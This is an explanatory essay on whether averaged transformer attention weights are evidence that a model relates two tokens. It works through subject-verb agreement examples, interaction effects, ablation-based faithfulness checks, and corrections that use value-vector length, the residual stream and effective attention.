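# Averaged attention weights as evidence of which tokens a transformer relates

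## How attention weights become a score for a pair of tokens

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, reads text as a sequence of small units called tokens. At many points in its computation, it gives each pair of tokens an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly one token feeds into the model's internal description of the other. A large model can produce a thousand or more of these weights for a single pair, so analysts often average them. If the average is high, they conclude that the model relates the two tokens.

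In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are old," the verb must be "are" because its subject, "keys", is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" comes right before the verb. A model that gets such verbs right must somehow carry the information that "keys" is plural across the words in between. A high average weight between "are" and "keys" could be taken as evidence that the model is doing this, but that conclusion may not follow.

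### From text to weights

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) point out in *Robustness is Important* that OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the number 0.1875 as four tokens: "0", ".", "187" and "5". Each token has a position in the sequence, and each position holds a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At the start, this vector encodes little more than the token's identity and position. The model's layers then update the vector one after another.

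*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves content between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

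The attention part consists of several heads, which run in parallel. Every head has its own learned matrices, and with three of them it turns the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The query serves the position that receives content, and the key and value serve the positions that supply it. For a receiving position $i$ and a source position $j$, the attention weight is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

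where $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product of query and key and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The function that exponentiates a list of scores and divides each by the total is the softmax. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to grow large, which they suspected would leave the softmax with very small gradients to learn from.

One row of weights is easy to compute by hand. Suppose the whole text is "keys", "cabinet" and "are", a head's query and key vectors have four entries each (so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$), and the query at "are" is (2, 1, 0, 1). The key vectors below are invented.

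| Source | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| cabinet | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| are | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.107, gives the weights. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. If the values were (4, 0) for "keys", (0, 4) for "cabinet" and (2, 2) for "are", the result at "are" would be (2.84, 1.16), most of which comes from "keys".

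To return that result to the residual stream, Vaswani and colleagues concatenate the outputs of all heads and multiply the combined vector by an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and summing the results. Through one head, source position $j$ therefore contributes $A_{ij} W_O v_j$, the product of the attention weight, the head's slice of the output matrix and the value vector. Popovič and Färber (2026) use this product in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* to trace a recalled fact to individual heads and tokens.

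Models differ in which positions can draw on which others. In BERT, a Google model that much of the early research on attention examined, every position can draw on every other. Models that write text, such as the GPT and Llama families, apply a mask that sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In these models, "are" can draw on the earlier word "keys", but not the reverse.

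Under the mask, a text-writing model predicts each token from the vector at the position before it, so it predicts "are" rather than "is" at the position of "cabinet". The weights from "are" to "keys" are used to predict the next token, after the verb is already in the text. An analyst who wants the weights behind the choice of verb therefore has to read the row for "cabinet".

### The average and its variants

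A head produces one such row for every position, hence a square matrix for the whole text. BERT's base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each pair of tokens has 144 weights in each direction. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, a method for finding hidden triggers in text classifiers, define the mean attention matrix over $L$ layers with $H$ heads each as

$$\bar{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{L \cdot H} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

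For a toy model with two layers of two heads, the row of "are" might look like this, with the head computed above in the first line:

| Weights from "are" to | keys | cabinet | are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Layer 2, head 2 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four heads differ a lot, as heads in real models do. Averaging keeps only the bottom row, where the score linking "are" to "keys" is twice the score linking "are" to "cabinet".

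Rows of the averaged matrix still sum to 1. Columns do not, and Das and colleagues add up each column to score how much attention a token receives from the whole text. In a masked model such totals favour early tokens for a reason that has nothing to do with meaning. Let every position in a three-token text spread its attention evenly over what it can see: the rows are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the columns add up to 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. (In real models the first token often collects a large share on top of that.)

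Researchers vary this calculation in several ways, and the choice can change the result. Some use a single layer. In the toy table, layer 1 alone gives "keys" 0.49 and layer 2 alone gives it 0.31. *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026) scores documents layer by layer and criticizes earlier work on the same task for pooling all layers as if each contributed equally. Others replace the mean with the maximum, reasoning that one strong head is enough to establish a link. "Keys" then gets 0.67 and "cabinet" 0.29, but "are" itself gets 0.80, and the row no longer sums to 1. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, also build a score from maximal attention and examine how consistent it stays across layers.

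*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) uses two rules for words split into several tokens, which made up about 8% of the words in its data. It sums the weights over a word's tokens for attention to the word, and averages them for attention from the word. If a tokenizer split "cabinet" into two pieces that received weights of 0.14 and 0.10, the word would receive 0.24. With these rules, the attention from each word still sums to 1. The same method works for longer stretches of text. To score how much a generated answer draws on a passage in the prompt, one sums over the tokens of the passage and averages over the tokens of the answer.

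The attention from token $i$ to token $j$ can differ from the attention from $j$ to $i$, but being related seems to be symmetric. An analyst who wants one number per pair can average the two weights, $(\bar{A}_{ij} + \bar{A}_{ji})/2$. In BERT, the two weights may differ widely. In a model with causal masking, one of them is always zero for any two different positions, so the average is half the other. Clark and colleagues kept the directions separate when they trained a small classifier to recover grammatical structure from BERT's attention, giving each head one learned coefficient per direction.

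### Who uses it

Researchers still use averaged attention weights as evidence. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, ten rows of synthetic numbers as examples and had it predict the value for a new row. Reversing the order of the examples changed the average error by almost 10%, although order carries no information in such data. To explain this, they averaged the attention weights over the model's 32 heads, summed them over the tokens of each example, and averaged over the tokens of the predicted number. The first and last examples received more attention than those in the middle, which they offer as a plausible explanation for the model's sensitivity to order. Their evidence is that the position of the examples affects both the prediction and the attention.

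*Precedent-Informed Reasoning* (2026), a paper on models that reason at needless length, inserts a marker that ends the model's reasoning and averages the attention weights from that marker to each earlier token over heads and layers. It treats a higher average as a greater contribution to the summarized thought. For models that take images as well as text, *RAVE* (2026) averages over layers and heads to report what share of an answer token's attention goes to the system prompt, the image, the question and the answer so far.

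Attention scores can also rank search results. In *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) put a set of documents and a query into one prompt and rank the documents by the attention they receive from the query's tokens, summed over all layers and heads. (Averaging over heads would give the same order.) They then repeat the run with the empty query "N/A" and subtract the resulting scores, because punctuation and other meaningless tokens otherwise score high. With Llama-3.1 8B, the method averaged 60.4 on a standard measure of ranking quality, against 52.0 when the same model had to write out a ranking. The lead shrinks to half a point when every benchmark counts equally. The corrected scores therefore carry information about which documents are relevant, but they don't establish that the model used those documents.

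*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026), the broadest recent study, averaged attention over heads and receiving positions in 67 open models and 850 documents. It scaled each weight by the size of the head's output from the source token and removed the effect of position in the text. A model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document (1 would be an identical ordering), but only 0.02 on different documents. Unscaled weights gave similar agreement. In one small model, the unscaled averages had a correlation of 0.53 with the output's sensitivity to small changes in each token's starting vector. The study is the best evidence so far that an average over heads captures something about the text. But it tests the total attention each token receives, and even when that total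 is right, averaging can still pair "are" with the wrong token.

Software makes this habit easy. PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for building neural networks, has a ready-made attention layer called *MultiheadAttention*. According to its documentation, the layer returns the average over heads by default, because `need_weights` and `average_attn_weights` are both true unless the user changes them. A user who wants the weights for each head has to set `average_attn_weights` to false. Older versions had no such setting. The code in the forum thread *Getting nn.MultiHeadAttention attention weights for each head* always averaged over the heads, and the advice there was to edit the library. The default averages only over heads within a layer, so users who want an average over layers have to compute it themselves.

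In *Interpreting averaged attention weights from multihead attention*, a user on the same forum asks why the library returns a plain mean instead of weighting the heads the way the model does. The model has no single weight per head that the library could use. Its output matrix combines the vectors that the heads produce, and how much a head adds depends on those vectors as well as on the matrix.

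### Why people take the shortcut

Analysts use averaged attention weights mostly because they take little extra work to obtain. The model computes the weights anyway, so an analyst needs no training, labelled data or second model. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), an interpretability study that averages attention over 16 heads before it turns to experiments on the model, calls attention patterns "the cheapest evidence" and warns that a reader may mistake them for the answer. The weights are not always available, however. PyTorch advises users to turn attention weights off for best performance, since its optimized routine does not return them. Chen and colleagues tested their method only on models with public weights because it needs access to every layer and head.

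Attention weights look like an explanation. Clark and colleagues wrote that a weight "has a clear meaning", namely how much a word counts in computing the next representation of the current word. Weights are positive, so they don't cancel when averaged, but they also can't show that a token counted against an outcome. They sum to 1, so they read like percentages, but an even share shrinks as the text grows. A weight of 0.05 is half the even share in a text of ten tokens and fifty times the even share in a text of a thousand. *Deneb-Vritra* allows for this by comparing the attention that a group of tokens receives with the group's share of the text.

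Inferring a link between two tokens from a high average attention weight requires four assumptions, none of which follows from the softmax formula. The first is that a weight measures how much content one position receives from another, and the second is that averaging over heads preserves that measure. The third is that a position in a late layer still represents the token that started there, despite many updates. The fourth is that the content received changes the output.

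## What it can mean for a model to relate two tokens

An analyst who writes that a model relates "are" to "keys" can mean at least four things. The weakest is that a head attends from one token to the other, which the analyst can test by reading the attention weight. But softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero, so every head attends to every visible token. The claim is therefore informative only as a comparison, for example with an equal share of the attention or with the weights of other tokens.

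A stronger claim is that content passes from one position to the other. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so we can test this claim by measuring the length of the product. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), a method for shortening prompts, scores tokens with tools based on this length. In the worked example above, "keys" had a weight of 0.665 and a value of (4, 0), so it supplied a vector of length 2.66, while "cabinet" supplied one of length 0.98.

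A still stronger claim is that the output depends on the two tokens jointly, so that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time attribute positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the combination. Testing for joint dependence requires changing the input and observing how the output changes.

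Finally, the two tokens may stand in a relation that people define without reference to any model, such as subject and verb. To test whether a model's scores reflect such a relation, researchers compare them with annotators' judgments or a parser's output. Scores that match the grammar carry grammatical information, but the model may not use it to choose the verb. In "The keys to the cabinets are old", the subject is "keys", but a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinets", gets the verb right without using "keys".

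### The interaction effect

Joint dependence has a standard measure. Let $f$ be the score that the model gives to some output, such as the word "are". The interaction effect of tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$I_{ij} = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{without } i) - f(\text{without } j) + f(\text{neither})$$

The first two rows below have the same score with both tokens and the same score with neither, yet their interactions differ.

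| Case | Both | Without the first | Without the second | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works only with the other | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Each adds its own amount | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | −4 |

Suppose the score is 5 with both tokens present, 1 with only the first, 1 with only the second, and 1 with neither. Neither token then has an effect alone. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) treats such an interaction as a logical AND, whose effect disappears if either word is masked. If the scores are instead 5, 3, 3 and 1, each token adds 2 whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is zero. A negative interaction means that the tokens are redundant.

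The measured interaction between two tokens depends on the scale of the score. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 0.8 with both tokens present, 0.4 with only one and 0.2 with neither. The interaction is 0.2 in probabilities but zero in log probabilities, because each token doubles the probability whether or not the other is there. A report of an interaction therefore needs to state the scale.

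How two tokens interact also depends on the rest of the text. In "not very bad", an example from *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020), "not" changes what "very bad" contributes. That paper's method blanks everything outside the group of words under study and compares the result with a fully blank input. *NeuroGame Transformer* (2026) instead computes the four-term formula for each set of other tokens that could remain, and averages the results. A text of 20 tokens has 262,144 such sets for every pair, so exact calculation is feasible only for short inputs.

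Methods can weight the sets in several ways, and their results can differ. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares methods on a film review that contains the words "completely blown away". Three of them rank "blown" and "away" as the strongest pair, with scores between 0.29 and 0.35. A fourth, which uses second derivatives of the model instead of removing words, gives its highest scores to punctuation.

### Why influence is weaker than a link

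Most published tests measure how a single source affects the output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) treats tokens as influential if removing them would substantially change what the model generates. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores each earlier token's influence using gradients, which measure how the prediction responds to tiny changes in the input, and then checks the scores by ablating tokens. Its scores for the whole predicted distribution and for the model's uncertainty beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 pairings of six models with two datasets.

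This sort of test can connect an input token to the token being predicted, for example by showing that "keys" raises the probability of "are", but it can't connect two input tokens. Removing "never" from the review changes the verdict, and removing "fails" may too, but neither result shows that the two words work together. In the table, removing one token lowers the score both when the interaction is 4 and when it is 0. When either token is enough on its own, removing just one changes nothing, so testing tokens one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

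Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, applied the four-term formula to pairs of tokens in BERT and GPT-2. They replaced one token, then the other, then both with padding, and computed the interaction over the model's whole set of output probabilities. The interaction weakened steadily with the distance between the two tokens, and with their distance from the token to be predicted. Ranking pairs by interaction therefore partly ranks them by distance. When the researchers compared pairs at equal distances, tokens within a fixed expression such as "break a leg" interacted more than average in BERT. In GPT-2, this held mainly when the tokens were further apart and further from the prediction. The measure is the length of a vector, which is never negative, so it can't distinguish tokens that complement each other from tokens that are redundant.

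Larger groups are harder because the number of combinations grows rapidly. Kang and colleagues mask many different subsets of the input, record the model's output each time and fit a function with terms for single inputs and for groups. This is feasible because only a few groups usually matter. On inputs too long for exhaustive methods, their function predicted the output under new masks up to 20% better than single-input scores did. They ran the method on a small Llama model with questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

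The method needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a text with 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reached similar accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. They used decision trees to exploit their observation that when a large group interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. As the number of runs grew, the accuracy of single-input scores levelled off while that of their method kept improving. This is good evidence that single-input scores were less accurate because they omit interactions, not because they had too little data.

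Unlike attention, which has a direction, the interaction effect is symmetric. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, measure how the presence of one token changes the importance of another, and this effect can differ in the two directions. In a medical prompt to Gemma 3, an open model from Google, "embolism" raised the importance of "pulmonary", while "pulmonary" lowered the importance of "embolism". They describe this part of their work as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts, so it illustrates the method more than it establishes anything about Gemma.

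A test can also target the connection between two positions. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, score the attention links inside BERT by how much they contribute to the output. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) adds these scores over heads and layers to get one number per pair. This number resembles averaged attention, except that links that do not affect the output add nothing to it. A link can affect the output even when the effects of the two tokens are additive.

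### Measuring whether a score is right

A proposed score for tokens or pairs needs a check, and the simplest is to replace a token with a blank and measure how the model's output changes. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small transformer to predict whether the verb after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. They replaced each token with a marker for unknown words and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They could then rank the tokens by this change and compare that ranking with the ranking by attention.

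A blank is itself an input, however, so the choice of blank affects the measured interaction. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages with known rules. In one language, a string is valid only if its first two symbols match, so the interaction between those symbols should rank above all others. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, a standard interaction measure scored 0.70 when the blank was a vector of zeros and 1.00 when they drew replacements from valid strings. They also tested the language model RoBERTa on English sentences, using a parser's output as the reference. There, zeros did slightly better than random words, and no choice of blank was best in both settings.

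Deleting tokens also produces unusual text. Without "keys", the example begins "The to the cabinet", and a fall in the probability of "are" may be a reaction to broken English. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* raises this objection against methods that keep only a few tokens, since in question answering the remaining text can be nonsense. As a remedy, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe training a new model on inputs with the high-scoring parts removed and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it measures what a different model can learn without those parts.

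For longer texts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the top-$k$ drop, which measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls when the $k$ sources with the highest scores are removed. If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.06, the drop is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. The drop doesn't depend on how a method ranks the remaining sources, and it can miss redundancy. If two sentences contain the same fact and the method puts only one of them in its top $k$, removing that sentence may change the probability very little. Fitting scores to many ablations doesn't fully solve this. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) criticizes ContextCite, an earlier method of that kind, for the same problem.

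Cohen-Wang and colleagues also test whether scores predict the effect of removing arbitrary sets of sources. They remove random sets, add up the scores of the sources that remain, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the measured probabilities. This correlation, the linear datamodeling score, is 1 when the two orderings agree completely.

Because this measure adds up single scores, it can be high even when the effect is entirely joint. Suppose each token has a score of 1 in the three cases in the table. The predictions are then 2 for both tokens, 1 for either token alone and 0 for neither. The rank correlation is 1 when each token adds its own amount. It is 0.82 both when each token works only with the other and when either one is enough. The measure doesn't distinguish an interaction of 4 from one of −4. It also doesn't reflect the size of an effect, since only the order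 counts.

All these checks test faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. If a model copies the grammatical number of the nearest noun, an explanation that highlights "keys" is plausible but unfaithful. Comparing scores with human labels tests plausibility, so the match between the three-sentence interaction and the annotators' choice is not by itself evidence of faithfulness, though the predictions under new masks are. To test explanations against a known answer, researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that gives away the label, and confirm that the model uses it. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures because earlier work found that the method ranked highest on one often ranks lowest on another.

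### The argument in four premises

Each of the four assumptions behind the shortcut is a premise that can fail on its own.

A source token with a high attention weight can still contribute little if its value vector is very short. Averaging weights across heads can also overstate a token's contribution, because the vectors that heads produce can cancel, while the weights only add up.

The premise about positions is doubtful in later layers because hidden layers attend over mixtures of tokens, as *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) points out. A late layer that puts a high weight on "cabinet" could therefore be reading information about "keys" that an earlier layer moved to that position. The premise about the output fails if blocking the content doesn't change the prediction.

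How many of these an analyst needs depends on what "relate" means in the conclusion.

| Conclusion | Sense of "relate" | What it needs beyond the average |
|---|---|---|
| Heads attend from one position to the other | Attention | Nothing |
| Content passes between the two positions | Transfer of content | The premises about weights and averaging |
| Content from the source token reaches the other position | Transfer of content | The premise about positions as well |
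| The source token influences the output through this connection | Influence of one source | All four premises |
| The output depends on the two tokens jointly | Joint dependence | All four premises and a test of interaction |
| The model uses the relation between a subject and its verb | External relation | All four premises, a comparison with the grammar and a test that the model uses it |

Even all four premises together do not establish joint dependence. At the position of "cabinet", where a text-generating model predicts the verb, a head could take the plural from "keys" and add 2 to the score of "are". It could add the same amount if "cabinet" were replaced by "drawer" or a blank. The weight from "cabinet" to "keys" would then be high and the content from "keys" would change the prediction, but the interaction between the two words would be zero.

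## The attention weight and the content it carries

Even within a single head, an attention weight may not measure how much content one position receives from another. The head's output also depends on the transformed value vectors, which are the value vectors multiplied by the head's slice of the output matrix. Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.8 and the word "keys" a weight of 0.2, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2.0. The comma then contributes a vector of length 0.08, while "keys" contributes one of length 0.40, which is five times as long even though "keys" has only a quarter of the comma's weight.

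The weights rank these two tokens in the wrong order because the weights differ by a factor of 4, while the lengths of the transformed vectors differ by a factor of 20. If all transformed vectors had the same length, the weights would always give the right order. So the premise depends on how much the lengths vary in real models and whether they correlate with the weights.

### Separate matrices for source and content

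Nothing in a head's design ties the two factors together. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues show that the head's matrices then combine into two products:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \qquad\qquad \text{content}_j = W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The query and key matrices appear only in the score, which sets the attention weight, while the value and output matrices appear only in the content. Training can therefore change what a head copies without changing where it copies from. Two heads might both put a weight of 0.7 on "keys", with one copying the fact that the word is plural and the other the fact that it names a physical object. Only the first fact helps to predict "are", though the weights are identical. A head can also copy content with the sign reversed. Elhage and colleagues suggest that some heads that attend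 mostly to the current position do this to delete information from the residual stream, in which case a high weight would mean that information is being removed.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) splits the attention score in GPT-2's first layer, where each position's vector is still the sum of a token vector and a position vector, into six terms. One term compares the two tokens, and in one head it is largest between "Jackson" and first names such as "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Terms that involve only positions raise the weights of any nearby tokens. Another term depends only on the source token, so it favours the same tokens from every receiving position. A high weight in this layer may therefore reflect an affinity between two words or just their closeness in the text, and none of the six terms involves the content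 that the weight carries.

### Measuring the length of what a head copies

One correction is to measure the product of the attention weight and the vector it multiplies, instead of the weight alone. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, score each source token by the length of its weighted, transformed vector, $\|A_{ij} W_O v_j\|$. They applied this to BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens each.

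Within a head, the standard deviation of the transformed vectors' lengths averaged 22% of their mean. Variation of that size would mostly reorder tokens with similar weights. But for some tokens, the lengths tended to fall as the weights rose. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator between passages in BERT's input, −0.34 for the marker at the start, and −0.25 for commas and full stops, compared with −0.06 for all other tokens. The separator is an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning, and its contribution, measured by vector length, was small. This fits an earlier finding by Clark and colleagues that changing the attention to the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions.

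Among ordinary words, rarer ones also tend to have longer transformed vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's rank and the length of its transformed vector. Rank had almost no correlation (0.06) with the attention a token receives, averaged over all 144 heads. At the same weight, BERT takes less content from words like "the" than from rare words, and averaged attention doesn't show this difference.

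Kobayashi and colleagues also checked both scores against human annotations of word alignment. They trained German-to-English translation models on proceedings of the European Parliament. Such a model attends from the English words it generates to the German words it translates, and an analyst can guess which German word an English word translates by taking the one with the highest score. At each step the model takes the previous English word as input and predicts the next, so an analyst can assign the row of weights to either word. The table gives the error rate of the guessed alignments, in percent, averaged over five training runs.

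| Row assigned to | Layers | Weights | Lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word being predicted | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word being predicted | Mean of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| The word just read | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| The word just read | Mean of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |

Lengths gave lower error than weights in every comparison. The best error rate, 25.0%, was lower than that of one standard alignment program (28.4%) but higher than that of another (21.0%). In the best layer, switching from weights to lengths lowered the error by about 5 or 6 points, while assigning each row of attention to the right word lowered it by 16 to 18. An analyst who uses lengths but reads the wrong row still has an error rate of 41.4% in the best layer.

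Some engineers have adopted the same correction. To save memory on long texts, a model can discard the stored keys and values of tokens that have received little attention. *Heavy-Hitter Oracle*, a well-known method of this kind, ranks tokens by accumulated attention alone. *DepthKV* (2026) also describes a version that multiplies this total by the length of each token's value vector.

### How much of a position stays its own

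The new vector at a position also includes what the residual stream already held there, and that part has no attention weight. In the worked example from the start, "keys" and "cabinet" together received a weight of 0.91 from "are" and contributed the vector (2.66, 0.98), of length 2.83. If the residual stream at "are" already holds (9, 12), and we ignore the output matrix, adding the small amount that "are" takes from itself gives (9.18, 12.18), of length 15.25. "Keys" and "cabinet" then account for 2.83 / (2.83 + 15.25), or 16%, of the sum of the two lengths, although they received 91% of the attention.

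Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, computed this share for BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. They also included layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned number. The table shows the average percentage that comes from other positions in one layer's attention part.

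| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Lengths of the transformed vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Lengths and the residual stream | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Lengths, the residual stream and normalization | 18.8 | 16.2 |

About 81% of the vector in BERT therefore comes from the position itself. (These percentages are ratios of lengths, not exact portions of the output, because vectors can partly cancel.) Abnar and Zuidema had assumed that attention and the residual stream count equally, which would put the share of other positions at 48.6%. The share is smaller than that because the value and output matrices shrink the vectors that pass through them, to 0.88 of their length on average in BERT-base by a rough estimate, and because the largest weights often fall on short vectors.

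The share was larger at positions where a mask hid the word BERT had to predict, which is where context matters most. At these positions it was 19 to 30% in the middle and later layers, compared with 15 to 20% overall. The share was smaller in larger models, at 37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in the largest.

Adding the residual stream doesn't change the order of the other source tokens, since it adds nothing to them, but it does change how the size of a score should be interpreted. An averaged weight of 0.40 from "are" to "keys" does not mean that 40% of the vector at "are" comes from "keys". In one layer of a model like BERT, the true share is probably far lower, though small shares can add up over many layers.

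Each new architecture needs its own version of this decomposition. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) had to derive it again for the Llama and Qwen language models because earlier work had covered only models like BERT.

### Different weights with the same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) raises a different objection. On a long text, many sets of attention weights produce exactly the same head output. For example, suppose a head's value vectors have a single entry, and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The head outputs 1 if it puts all its weight on the second token, and it also outputs 1 if it splits its weight equally between the first and third.

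| | Token with value 0 | Token with value 1 | Token with value 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights the model computed | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Alternative weights | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Effective attention for either row | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The token with value 1 has the highest weight in the first row and the lowest in the second, but the output is 1.0 both times. In general, each entry of the output puts one condition on the weights, and the rule that they sum to 1 adds another. The output of a BERT head has 64 entries, so there are 65 conditions. A text of more than 65 tokens has more weights than conditions, so the weights can change and still meet all of them. Softmax weights are always positive and stay positive if the change is small enough, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same output.

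Brunner and colleagues therefore propose effective attention, which removes from each row of weights the part that has no effect on the head's output. Both rows of weights in the table reduce to the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). In BERT, effective and ordinary attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. The peak in ordinary attention to the separator in the middle layers was absent from effective attention. In one passage about children of military families, the strongest effective weight between different positions linked the verb "make" with the pronoun "them" 48 positions away, a link that the weights on the markers had hidden. Brunner and colleagues warn against extrapolating from this one case.

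Effective attention scores are harder to use. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) notes that they can be negative or greater than 1, and that computing them requires decomposing a matrix for each of BERT's 144 heads. Effective attention also corrects less than adjusting the weights for vector length does. In a short sentence, it would usually leave the comma's weight of 0.8 unchanged, although the comma contributes almost nothing.

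The best reply to Brunner and colleagues is that the model did compute one particular set of weights, which an analyst can read directly. Their theorem concerns whether someone could recover those weights from the head's output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that the theorem covers only the step that applies the weights, not the step that produces them from queries and keys. With keys of 64 entries, changing the query can alter a row of weights in at most 64 independent ways, however long the text is. On a long text, therefore, most of the alternative weights that would give the same output are ones that no query could produce from the same keys.

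The table supports this reply. With the computed weights, the token with value 1 supplied 0.6 of the output and the token with value 2 supplied 0.4. Effective attention gives the same total but attributes 0.2 to the first token and 0.8 to the second, which reverses their order. The theorem does count against claims about what would have happened with other weights, because some large changes to the weights would not have changed the output.

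Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, try to defend such claims with a variant called efficient attention, whose rows still sum to 1. In their experiments, replacing one set of efficient weights with another changed the model's predictions. Efficient weights can be negative, although they claim to prove otherwise. For example, with values of 0, 1 and 2 and attention weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, their formula gives efficient weights of 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09.

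### What length leaves out

The length of the vector a token contributes is a better measure than its attention weight, but it ignores direction. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). Their lengths are 3, 2 and 1, so the token that contributed (−2, 0) ranks second, even though its vector points away from the output and removing it would lengthen the output to (3, 1). *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the fact that a head's output is never longer than the weighted sum of its value vectors' lengths. If most of the weight falls on very short vectors, the output must be short. But long vectors don't guarantee a long output, because they can cancel completely.

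*Contribution Weights* (2026) tests how much the direction of the value vector matters in current models. It uses the first token of a text, which often receives most of the attention. On a collection of educational web pages, it compares the token's average attention weight with two scores, one that includes the value vector's length and one that includes both its length and direction.

| Share of the first token | Attention weight | With length | With length and direction |
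|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.632 | 0.147 | 0.243 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.708 | 0.159 | 0.142 |

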